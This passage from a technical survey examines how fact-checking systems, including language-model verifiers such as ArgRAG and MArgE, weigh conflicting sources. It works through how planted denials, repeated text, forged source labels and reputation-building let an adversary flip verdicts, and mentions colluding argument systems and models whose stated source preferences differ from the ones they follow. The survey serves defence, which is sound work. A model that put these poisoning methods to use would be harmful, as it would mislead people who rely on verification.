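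Without a ranking, a single denial blocks the verdict on r, as it does under the every-subset rule. But a denial alone cannot flip the verdict under the grounded semantics, because the honest reports attack it back. To flip it, the adversary needs an unanswered attack, such as a second planted document stating that Sources 1 and 2 are forgeries. If no source disputes that claim, the grounded semantics accepts it, rejects R1 and R2, and then accepts N3.

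The stable semantics has a worse weakness. Suppose an adversary plants three documents that never mention the batch. Each claims that the next is a forgery, and the third claims that the first is. Because of this circle, no conflict-free set attacks every argument outside it, so the whole framework has no stable extension. Under the usual definition, a verifier cautiously accepts an argument if it belongs to every extension. With no extensions, the verifier accepts every argument, including both R1 and N3. The grounded and preferred semantics leave the three forgery claims undecided and still accept P5.

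### Building arguments from premises and rules

Dung's theory takes arguments and attacks as given, so a verifier's designer must decide how to construct them. In the usual construction, which Cayrol and colleagues describe, an argument is a set of assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. Allowing an argument's assumptions to contradict each other can let explosion back in. By explosion, Sources 1 and 3 would then provide an argument for not-p, which would attack P5. All six arguments would have an attacker, so the grounded semantics would accept none of them. Requiring each argument's assumptions to be consistent prevents this.

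Recognising attacks only between directly opposite conclusions is also a mistake. If the adversary plants not-w instead of not-r, the new argument conflicts with W1 and W2, but nothing attacks R1 or R2. One preferred extension then accepts both r and not-w, and explosion returns if the verifier passes this extension and the rule r → w to an ordinary solver. The usual construction avoids this because not-w and the rule together give an argument for not-r, which attacks R1 and R2.

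### Numerical strengths and DF-QuAD

A gradual semantics gives each argument a numerical strength instead of accepting or rejecting it. Each argument starts with a base score, usually between 0 and 1, and other arguments can support it as well as attack it. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) splits the calculation into two steps. One function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters, and another uses the result to adjust the base score.

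Most of the claim verifiers below use DF-QuAD, which comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. It combines n strengths as follows:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

If there are no strengths to combine, F is 0. Let v₀ be an argument's base score, vₛ the combined strength of its supporters and vₐ that of its attackers. Its final strength is:

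- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the supporters are stronger
- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attackers are stronger
- v₀ if they are equal.

Suppose the claim r has a base score of 0.5 and each source has 0.6. Sources 1 and 2 support r, so vₛ = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Source 3 attacks it, so vₐ = 0.6. The final strength of r is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.62. Because p has one supporter and no attackers, its strength is 0.80. The strength of b stays at 0.5.

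These results are reasonable, but w is harder to handle. If w also starts at 0.5 and its only supporter is r, with strength 0.62, its final strength is 0.81. The verifier is then more confident of the withdrawal than of the recall it was inferred from. This happens because DF-QuAD treats support as extra evidence on top of the base score, whereas Source 4 is a rule of inference. Starting w at 0 would give it the same strength as r, but it would also make a claim with no evidence look refuted.

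### Verifiers that argue from a model's memory

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write one argument for a claim and one against it. The same model gives each argument a base score, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength. The system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise. A deeper version also writes one argument for and one against each of the first two.

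This was tested on 500 claims from each of three datasets, with half of the claims true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim contains claims that require several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exams. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o mini and one argument for and one against each claim.

| Dataset | Best ordinary prompt | Model's confidence in the claim, no arguments | Arguments, model scores the claim | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 |
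|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | 79% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| StrategyClaim | 77% | 74% | 74% | 66% |
| MedClaim | 74% | 71% | 71% | 62% |

When the model also scored the claim, adding arguments raised accuracy by two points on one dataset and not at all on the others. When the claim started at 0.5, the verdict depended only on which argument had the higher score, and accuracy fell. Some other models gained more on TruthfulClaim. Mixtral's accuracy, for example, rose from 77 to 81 percent. But most of the accuracy seems to come from the model's initial score for the claim.

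The method gives a verdict that users can inspect and correct. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an argument with a score of 0.9. A user who spotted a fallacy in that argument lowered its score to 0.5, and the verdict changed to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument against a claim never raises the claim's strength, and adding one for it never lowers it. This guarantee helps honest users, but it also means that a planted denial can never strengthen the claim it targets once the system has recognised it as an attack.

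*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments from several models. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each write up to three arguments about the claim and, in the deeper version, up to three about each of those arguments. The system joins the resulting trees and can merge arguments with similar meanings. GPT-4o mini then rates each argument for relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength from these ratings and the structure of the tree. The table gives accuracy on new samples from the same three datasets.

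| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 (one layer) | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini scores the claim (two layers) | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Having GPT-4o mini score the claim raised accuracy by about 13 points on average, far more than any other design choice. The complete system, MArgE, did better than GPT-4o mini alone on two datasets and worse on the third. Its results also varied less than those of free debate between two models with GPT-4o mini as judge. With Llama and Phi, debate scored between 59.4 and 84.2 percent on TruthfulClaim, depending on which model went first and which side each defended, while MArgE scored about 82 percent.

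Neither system uses models trained for the task. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train a model through the semantics. A language model writes any number of arguments for and against a claim, and a second model scores them. The claim always starts at 0.5, so the verdict depends on the arguments. A final strength of at least 2/3 means "true", at most 1/3 means "false", and anything between means "uncertain". With these thresholds, the claim about the recall would be uncertain at 0.62, and the claim about the batch's origin would be true at 0.80.

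Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the researchers can compute how a small change in each argument's score would change the claim's strength. They train the scoring model to bring the claim's strength close to 1 for true claims, 0 for false ones and 0.5 for uncertain ones, which doesn't require anyone to label individual arguments. They also train the model that writes the arguments, rewarding it when the resulting strength falls in the right range.

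The evaluation used Qwen3-8B on 750 claims split equally between the three labels (TFU) and on 1,746 claims from AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC figures are balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight, so guessing would score about 33 percent.

| System | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, supervised training | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 48.5% |
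| Arguments, untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained scores (best on TFU) | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments, trained scores (best on AVeriTeC) | 59.0% | 47.1% |

Training the scores clearly improved the argument-based systems, and the best of them roughly matched direct answers. Also training the argument writer helped little, and combining the trained writer with the best trained scorers gave no further gain. The TFU results need some caution because the uncertain claims in TFU come from a separate dataset of debate topics, so a model may recognise them partly by their style. The system also judges AVeriTeC claims without reading any documents, which probably explains some of the low scores there.

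### ArgRAG and retrieved evidence

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved passages as the arguments. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then lists which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. Every passage and the claim start with a strength of 0.5, and the system answers "true" if the claim ends at 0.5 or above.

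ArgRAG uses the quadratic energy formula instead of DF-QuAD's. Let E be the total strength of an argument's supporters minus that of its attackers. If E is positive, the argument's strength rises from its base score towards 1 by a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the remaining distance. If E is negative, the strength falls towards 0 in the same way. Passages that support or attack each other change each other's strengths, so the program repeats the calculation until the strengths settle.

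The researchers tested ArgRAG on two datasets. PubHealth contains public health claims, which they checked against Wikipedia. RAGuard contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates. Its evidence comes from Reddit discussions and includes misleading posts. The table compares ArgRAG using ten passages with the same model using no documents and with the best ordinary RAG method tested.

| Dataset | Model | No documents | Best ordinary RAG | ArgRAG |
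|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 75.6% | 83.8% |
| PubHealth | GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| PubHealth | GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8% | 67.0% | 89.8% |
| RAGuard | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| RAGuard | GPT-4o mini | 77.1% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| RAGuard | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.5% | 73.7% | 80.4% |

ArgRAG's large gains over ordinary RAG overstate what the argument graph contributes. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG queries the model without them, and the model without documents usually did better in these tests than ordinary RAG. Compared with the model without documents, which is a fairer baseline, ArgRAG gains 1.2 to 6.0 points on PubHealth and 3.6 to 7.9 on RAGuard.

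Zhu and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately. Including links between passages raised accuracy, especially on RAGuard, but made the results more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Replacing quadratic energy with DF-QuAD or a third formula made little difference.

### Misleading evidence and adaptive adversaries

RAGuard tests whether a verifier can cope with misleading evidence found on the internet, using Reddit posts that were not written to deceive ArgRAG. None of the four evaluations includes an adaptive adversary, which would study the verifier and rewrite a document until the verdict changed. Argumentative LLMs, MArgE and the trained system had no retrieved documents for an adversary to alter. Ng and colleagues expect their scoring model to give lower scores to arguments from a malicious participant, but they leave testing this to future work.

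An adaptive adversary would probably target the language model that labels and scores the arguments, since the arithmetic after that is fixed. If Source 3's wording led the model to label Source 2 as contradicting the recall, r would have one supporter and two attackers, and its strength under DF-QuAD would fall from 0.62 to 0.38. ArgRAG also treats each retrieved passage as a separate argument, so one long planted document could provide several attackers.

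### When the strongest answer is the one with most votes

The formulas look more discerning than a vote, but under some conditions they produce the same winner. Suppose k sources support a claim and m attack it, every source has the same score s between 0 and 1, and the sources have no links to one another. With a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of

0.5 + 0.5 × [(1 − s)ᵐ − (1 − s)ᵏ]

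This is above 0.5 exactly when k is greater than m. Similarly, if a question has several possible answers, all with the same base score and each supported only by the sources that give it, an answer's strength grows with the number of those sources, so the answer with the most votes is the strongest. A testbed for personal-memory systems has also shown this in practice. More generally, the combining function ignores the order of the sources, so when their strengths are all equal, its result depends only on how many there are on each side.

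DF-QuAD can even be less informative than a count. Zhu and colleagues note that its strengths can saturate, so that further arguments stop changing them. With two denials at 0.6, the strength of claim r cannot rise above 0.58, however many sources with the same score report the recall, so a verifier using the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 would remain uncertain.

Some other gradual semantics take no numbers as input and use only the attacks between arguments. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) compares several of these. In the h-categoriser, an argument's strength is 1 divided by (1 + the total strength of its attackers). In the recall graph, this gives R1 and R2 a strength of 0.71 and N3 0.41. The max-based semantics counts only the strongest attacker and gives all three 0.62. Under this rule, a group of weak sources cannot outweigh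 a strong one, but independent confirmation doesn't help an honest claim either.

### Who sets the scores and the attacks

Defenders of argumentation can reply that sources are rarely equal and do comment on one another. Unequal scores change the result. If Source 3's score drops from 0.6 to 0.2, r rises from 0.62 to 0.82. If the score instead rises to 0.9, r falls to 0.47, and a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the recall even though two sources report it and only one denies it.

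Attacks between sources help if they carry new information. Suppose the drug regulator publishes a notice, with a score of 0.9, saying that Source 3 is a forgery. Source 3's strength falls from 0.6 to 0.06, and r rises to 0.89. But an adversary can use the same mechanism. If the planted document attacks Sources 1 and 2 as forgeries with a score of 0.6, and nobody answers it, the strength of each falls to 0.24 and r ends at 0.41.

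The links that ArgRAG adds are less informative, because they mostly restate which passages agree. Sources 1 and 2 would support each other, and both would exchange attacks with Source 3. Under ArgRAG's formula, these links raise r from 0.60 to 0.71 by strengthening the majority. They would strengthen a planted majority in the same way.

The method's value therefore depends on where the base scores come from. Zhu and colleagues got lower accuracy when they used the retriever's relevance scores as base scores than when they started every passage at 0.5. The other verifiers rely on a language model's judgement, which an adversary can try to influence. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a scoring system for disputed data labels. The researchers picked the base scores in its warranty example by hand to illustrate the method, and they warn that the resulting strengths are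 not calibrated probabilities.

Whoever sets the numbers can often determine the verdict. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) studies how to find weights for attacks and supports that give a claim a chosen strength. In its example, a user thinks a film's score of 0.827 is too high and wants weights that lower it to 0.3. Choosing weights this way lets users correct a system that misjudges their preferences, but for a factual claim such as the recall, the verifier needs evidence for its weights that doesn't depend on the desired verdict.

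### How much change a framework withstands

Cayrol and colleagues classify what can happen when someone adds an argument to a framework. Before Source 3 arrives, the recall framework has no attacks and one preferred extension. Adding N3 creates a second preferred extension, and they call this a questioning change. The grounded extension is still unique but loses the arguments for r and w, which is an altering change. Without Source 5, the grounded extension would have become empty, which is a destructive change. The classification is partly meant to help debaters choose an argument that will have the effect they want, and an adversary could use it the same way.

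Bistarelli, Santini and Taticchi (2018), in *On Looking for Local Expansion Invariants in Argumentation Semantics*, measure robustness by how many attacks someone can add between existing arguments before the conflict-free or admissible sets change. A new attack leaves the conflict-free sets unchanged only if the two arguments already conflict or one of them attacks itself. The four honest sources have no conflicts, so the first new attack changes the conflict-free sets. With Source 3 included, exactly two new attacks leave them unchanged, from W1 to N3 and from W2 to N3. Unanimous evidence therefore gets a lower robustness score than disputed evidence. The measure also doesn't cover new arguments, which a planted document adds.

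For a verifier, it is more useful to know how much each source affects the verdict. Al Anaissy and colleagues study ways to measure this, starting from the idea of deleting an argument and comparing the scores. In the DF-QuAD example, deleting Source 3 raises r by 0.30, from 0.62 to 0.92, while deleting Source 1 lowers it by only 0.12, to 0.50. A person with time to check one document should therefore check Source 3.

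### Corrupt participants

In some verifiers, one system argues for a claim and another argues against it. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) models such disputes as a game. Two players hold private arguments and take turns adding some of them to a common pool. A player loses if they cannot make the pool favour their side by the end of their turn. The paper considers two kinds of corruption: espionage, in which one player secretly learns the other's arguments, and collusion, in which the players agree on who will win.

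Colluding players have to make their moves look honest. In one of Maher's examples, a player throws the game by adding an unnecessary argument that disables her own best reply. Maher therefore proposes that players may add only the arguments they need to achieve their aim on that turn. He proves that this rule never disadvantages an honest player. Under the grounded and stable semantics, it also makes planning a disguised collusion computationally harder than playing honestly, given a widely believed assumption in complexity theory. Finding a sure way to win through espionage is harder still.

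No rule of play can exclude collusion entirely. Sometimes a player has two reasonable moves, one that wins and one that loses, and an honest player cannot tell which is which. A colluding player can choose the losing move, and forbidding it would restrict honest players too. The computational barrier also concerns the worst case as disputes grow. In a dispute as small as the one over the recall, two colluding systems could check every sequence of moves almost instantly.

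## Estimating how reliable each source is

The methods that settle the dispute over the recall, instead of only reporting it, need a ranking or weights, such as search ranks, trust in a source's expertise or DF-QuAD's base scores. A verifier can compute these from how its sources agree and disagree, learn them from past cases with known answers, or leave the judgement to a language model.

### Truth discovery

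*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes truth discovery as combining conflicting information from many sources by estimating how reliable each source is. The method doesn't need to be given the right answers. It treats a source as trustworthy if its claims are believable, and a claim as believable if trustworthy sources make it. Because each estimate depends on the other, a program starts with a guess about trust, then computes belief and trust in turn until the values stop changing much.

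Yin, Han and Yu proposed an early method, TruthFinder, in 2008. As *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes it, a source's trust is the average confidence of its claims, and its chance of error is 1 minus its trust. A claim is wrong only if all its sources are wrong, so the program multiplies their chances of error. In the simplest version, the claim's confidence is 1 minus that product. The full version also adjusts for similar values and possible copying.

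Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, object that this formula ignores the sources that disagree. In their formula, a source with accuracy A contributes a factor of A/(1 − A) to its claim when that claim has only one alternative, as with r (the maker recalled the batch) and not-r. The program multiplies the factors on each side and scales the two results so that they add to 1.

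The table shows two rounds of both formulas on Sources 1 to 3, starting with a trust of 0.8 for each source. Each source makes only one claim about the recall, so its new trust equals the confidence of that claim.

| Formula | Round | Confidence in r | Confidence in not-r | New trust in Sources 1 and 2 | New trust in Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthFinder, simplified | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
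| TruthFinder, simplified | 2 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Dong and colleagues | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Dong and colleagues | 2 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

The simplified TruthFinder gives high confidence to both r and its denial. The other formula favors the recall, but with far too much confidence. The only evidence is a two-to-one vote, which the formula uses first to lower Source 3's estimated reliability and then, in the next round, to discount its report. If the adversary planted two more denials, the same calculation would approach certainty that there was no recall.

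Truth discovery can do better than a vote only when sources make many overlapping claims, so that their agreement on other subjects can be used to estimate their reliability on this one. A fact-checker that encounters most websites only once would have to keep records across many questions. Dong and colleagues also assume that each question has exactly one true value, which fits r but not a question that could be about either of two people called Michael Jordan.

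Most work on these algorithms compares them by experiment. Joseph Singleton and Richard Booth instead treat truth discovery as a problem in social choice, the theory of voting rules. They set out general conditions that a reasonable method should meet and prove that some of them are incompatible.

### Copied sources

Copying breaks truth discovery because a repeated error looks like independent confirmation. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five websites that list the employers of five database researchers. Only site A is right about all five researchers. Sites D and E copied from C and introduced some errors of their own.

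| Researcher | Correct employer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT (A, C and D) | Berkeley (B), Microsoft (E) |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research (A and B) | Wisconsin (C, D and E) |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research (all five) | none |
| Carey | UC Irvine (A) | AT&T (B), BEA (C, D and E) |
| Halevy | Google (A and B) | Washington (C, D and E) |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. TruthFinder does no better, since it concludes that everything on site C is true.

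Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true answers, because two careful sources will often agree on the one true answer but rarely choose the same false answer out of many. For their real data, Dong and colleagues used settings in which independent sources are wrong 20 percent of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier takes 80 percent of its values from elsewhere. Under their equations, each shared false value then multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, each shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

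To detect copying, the program needs estimates of which values are false, and those estimates depend on which sources copied. It therefore alternates between the two. In the first round on the example, it gives a probability of 0.87 that A and B are dependent, because they share three values, and 0.99 for each pair among C, D and E. It then discounts the votes of likely copiers and picks the winning values. A and B share only values that won, so their probability of dependence falls to 0.18, while C, D and E are still rated as likely copiers. This corrects every employer except Carey's. When the program also estimates each source's accuracy, it gradually gives A more weight and corrects Carey's too.

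Dong and colleagues tested their methods by using 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores to identify each book's authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Source accuracy only | 79% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| TruthFinder, including similarity between author lists | 83% |
| Accuracy and copy detection | 87% |
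| Accuracy, copy detection and similarity between author lists | 89% |

How often a bookstore was copied was a poor guide to its accuracy. The ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most had an average estimated accuracy of 0.75, and a majority vote among them got only 58 percent of the books right. In simulations where four fifths of the sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain vote, because copied errors raised the estimated accuracy of the sources that made them.

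In the recall example, suppose the program gives a probability of 0.9 that Source 2 copied Source 1. With the same settings, Source 2's vote shrinks from 1 to 0.28, and the count becomes 1.28 to 1. But such a high probability is hard to reach from yes-or-no claims, which have only one false answer. Two independent sources will often make the same mistake, so each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. A verifier looking for copies should compare details such as dates, quantities and misspelt names.

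### Learning how each source errs

If a verifier has past cases with known answers, it can learn how each source goes wrong instead of inferring it from agreement. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, built a testbed that compares this approach with votes and language models. It simulates a personal assistant whose records about its user conflict. The five sources describe the same 30 days:

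- A long-term profile, which may be out of date.
- A planner, which is optimistic.
- A daily self-report, which overstates sleep and exercise and understates working hours.
- An objective log of payments, calendar entries and timesheets, which is incomplete.
- A device log, which has missing days and fields.

The researchers generated 480 fictional people with each of four random seeds and asked 18 multiple-choice questions about each person, for a total of 34,560 cases. Because a program generated the underlying events, the correct answers are known exactly. GPT-5.4 read each of the five sources separately and extracted its answer to each question. Different methods then combined the five answers. For each seed, the trained methods learned from 216 people, and the test used another 120.

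| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | about 69% |
| Best prompted language model | 70.0% |
| Best single source for each question | 77.3% |
| Resolver trained on labelled cases | 80.3% |

Voting did worse than picking one source per question because several sources can be wrong in the same direction. In one case, the question was what share of a person's meals were home-cooked. The true share was 57 percent, which falls in the 40 to 69 percent band. Only the profile pointed to that band. The planner always gave priority to home cooking, the self-report exaggerated, and the objective log recorded deliveries but no cooking, so all three pointed to 70 percent or more. The device log had no data on food. The trained resolver chose the correct band despite the three-to-one majority against it.

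For each source and question, the resolver uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the source gives each answer for each possible true answer. To judge a candidate answer, it starts with how common that answer is, then multiplies by the probability that each source would report what it did if the candidate were true. A planner that nearly always points to "70 or more" therefore has little influence when it does so. The best version keeps separate tables for three types of people and infers a person's type from the pattern of reports, but a version without this refinement also reached about 80 percent.

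A confusion matrix holds more information than a single reliability score because it can give a source's denials and admissions different weights. Suppose a drug maker's press office denies 95 percent of real recalls and 99 percent of false rumours. Its denial is almost no evidence, since it multiplies the odds against a recall by only 1.04, but its admission multiplies the odds in favour of one by 5.

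Language models did badly even when the prompt described how each source tends to err, as it did for the score of 70.0 percent. Reading errors explain little of the gap, since GPT-5.4 scored 71.4 percent when given the same extracted answers as the resolver. The comparison is uneven because only the resolver had labelled cases to learn from. Giving GPT-5.4 three solved examples per question raised its score to 75.4 percent in a run on one of the four seeds.

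The resolver also abstained more effectively. It gives no answer when the probabilities of its two best candidates are too close, with the threshold set on separate data. This raised its accuracy to 85.3 percent on the 78.3 percent of questions it answered. The best language model reached 71.0 percent on the 95.4 percent it answered, and DeepSeek V3.2 never abstained. But abstaining can also withhold correct answers, as in the case of the home-cooked meals, where the resolver's top candidate was right but the margin was too small.

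These sources have consistent, learnable biases, and none is adversarial. Yang and colleagues list adversarial reports among the features of real data that the testbed may lack. The method would also have no confusion matrix for the unknown website behind Source 3.

### What language models treat as credible

A fact-checker that gives conflicting documents to a language model relies on however the model learned to weigh evidence in training. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. They collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and showed models one passage from each side. The models mostly followed the passage that was more relevant to the question. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made a passage win substantially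 more often, while adding scientific references or changing the style in other ways had little effect or hurt. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. The experiment also left out web addresses and publication dates, so it tested the effect of a passage's text, not its publisher's reputation.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how a source's reputation affects which claims 13 open-weight models prefer. They wrote pairs of tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, place or product, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government bodies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but the bookstore results suggest that relying on popularity is risky.

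Repetition overturned this ranking. When a government body contradicted a table from social media, all 13 models favoured the social media version if two accounts each supplied the table or if one account's table appeared twice. The average shift was about 34 percentage points with two accounts and 30 with one, but only about 6 when the researchers listed both accounts above a single copy of the table. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, so an adversary may only need to get the same denial into the prompt twice.

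Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Combining fine-tuning with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 78 percent for one small model in conflicts between government and social media sources. Schuster and colleagues forced models to choose an answer without reasoning steps, so models that reason first may behave differently. Removing duplicate passages before the model reads them is a simple precaution, but it would not catch a reworded copy.

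Models also prefer some sources over others of the same kind. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models have strong preferences for particular brands, and that these are similar across models. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found the same with 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. They examined pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected exactly one of the two. Models chose the worse item 68 percent of the time, at the median, when it came from a source they favoured and the better item came from one they avoided. When the sources were reversed, they chose the worse item 2 percent of the time.

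A source's name alone affects which items models select. Song and colleagues swapped the source labels on items while keeping the titles and content fixed, and every model selected items more often under a favoured label. These were choices about shopping and reading, so the size of the effect may not carry over to fact-checking. The bias toward favoured labels still matters because an adversary can easily forge one.

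Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to find these weights. In 38 of the 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model stated the opposite preference to the one it followed when facts conflicted. Wan and colleagues found little relation between the passages a model rated as convincing and those it followed. A verifier can avoid relying on hidden preferences by masking the source names, having the model extract only each document's claims, and applying weights in ordinary code, much as the testbed's resolver does.

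### Earning trust and spending it later

Any estimate of reliability based on past behaviour assumes that the source will keep behaving the same way. An adversary can exploit this by publishing accurate information until it would gain more from a false claim than it would lose from the damage to its reputation.

Suppose the website behind Source 3 has published nine other claims known to be true, while Sources 1 and 2 have no record. All three start with an accuracy of 0.8, and the verifier uses the accuracy formula of Dong and colleagues. In the first round, confidence in the recall is 0.80, as before. But Source 3's accuracy, now averaged over ten claims, rises to 0.92, so confidence in the recall falls to 0.58 in the second round. That lowers the accuracy of Sources 1 and 2, and in the third round confidence falls to 0.11, so the verifier accepts one planted denial over two honest reports.

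Copy detection does not protect against this. The adversary can copy its nine true claims from honest websites. Even if the program detects the copying, it discounts copied votes only among sources that give the same answer, and no other source denies the recall, so the adversary's denial keeps its full weight.

Dong and colleagues simulated a related attack, in which a group of sources tried to overturn true values supported by 25 other sources. A group made up of one source and exact copies of it could not falsify a single value, even with 1,000 members. But a group of four could falsify one value when the lead source was accurate about everything else and the other three copied only 80 percent of its values, filling in the rest at random. Such a group needed more than 700 members to falsify five values. Falsifying many values therefore takes many sources, but a seller who wants to suppress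 one recall warning needs to falsify only one value.

A verifier can limit the damage by capping the accuracy it assigns to any source. With a cap of 0.8, Source 3's nine true claims do not raise its estimated accuracy, and confidence in the recall stays at 0.80. But the cap applies to honest sources too. If the drug regulator denied the recall, its denial could not outweigh two reports from websites with no track record. An owner who exempts the regulator from the cap is ranking sources by hand again, and must also make sure that any document bearing the regulator's name really came from the regulator.

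## How planted contradictions change the verdict

An adversary who can plant one false denial of the recall can often plant several. Under some rules for handling contradictions, a single denial changes the verdict, while under others the verdict stays the same until the denials equal or outnumber the honest reports.

### Adding copies of Source 3

Suppose the adversary adds copies of Source 3 to the recall example while the four honest sources stay the same. The planted copies arrive last, and the verifier counts each one as a separate source. All sources have equal weight unless the rule ranks them. The table shows the verdict on r, the claim that the maker recalled the batch.

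| Rule | One planted denial | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at any contradiction | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Revision by the latest statement | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| Four-valued logic | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| What follows from every maximal consistent subset | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Grounded semantics | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Largest consistent subset | supported | undecided | refuted |
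| Summed distance | supported | undecided | refuted |
| DF-QuAD, cut-off at 0.5 | supported (0.62) | undecided (0.5) | refuted (0.452) |
| DF-QuAD, cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3 | undecided (0.62) | undecided (0.5) | undecided (0.452) |
| Ranking with Source 1 first | supported | supported | supported |

Under revision by the latest statement, the verifier must accept whatever arrives last, so one planted denial flips the verdict. Under four-valued logic, the every-subset rule or the grounded semantics, one denial blocks the verdict, but no number of denials flips it. In four-valued logic, r keeps its truth mark; under the every-subset rule, one maximal consistent subset still contains the honest reports; and under the grounded semantics, the honest arguments still attack the planted ones.

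The largest-subset and summed-distance rules count the denials against the two honest reports, so two denials produce a tie and three reverse the verdict. DF-QuAD with a single cut-off does the same. Three denials, each with a score of 0.6, have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, against 0.84 for the two reports, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.096 = 0.452.

The effect of two denials depends on how the system treats ties. ArgRAG returns "true" at a strength of exactly 0.5, so two denials would leave the verdict unchanged. Freedman and colleagues' first system returns "false" unless the strength is above 0.5, so two denials would be enough to flip the verdict.

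With the cut-offs of 1/3 and 2/3 used in Freedman and colleagues' later system, DF-QuAD behaves like the cautious rules. One denial leaves the recall uncertain, and no number of denials can make the verdict "false", because the claim's strength cannot fall below 0.42. This depends on two honest reports. If only Source 1 reported the recall, three denials would lower the strength to 0.332, just below the cut-off for "false".

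Every rule in the table leaves b, the claim that the maker is bankrupt, undecided. All except stopping also keep the verdict that the batch comes from Ohio. Removing explosion therefore prevents an adversary from proving an unrelated claim, but it does not protect the recall verdict.

### The margin trade-off

A verifier can require a minimum lead before it supports either side. Suppose n honest sources report r and k planted sources deny it. The verifier supports whichever side leads by at least t sources, where t is between 1 and n, and is otherwise undecided. It supports r as long as n − k is at least t, so an adversary needs n − t + 1 planted sources to leave the verifier undecided. Flipping the verdict takes n + t planted sources, because they must outnumber the honest ones by t.

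These two numbers always add up to 2n + 1. Raising the margin by one makes flipping cost one more source and blocking cost one fewer. With five honest sources, the costs are:

| Required margin | Planted sources needed to block | Planted sources needed to flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 |

A similar trade-off applies to every rule that depends only on the number of sources on each side and treats r and not-r alike. If m honest reports can preserve a verdict against n planted denials, then m planted denials can overturn n honest reports, because the rule is the same for both sides. For example, a verifier that requires two thirds of the sources to agree will keep its verdict when five planted denials oppose ten honest reports, but will reverse it when ten planted denials oppose five honest reports.

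The cautious rules are so easy to block because they don't let any number of sources overturn a single opposing report. This protects an honest report from planted sources, but it also means that honest reports can't outweigh one planted denial, however many there are.

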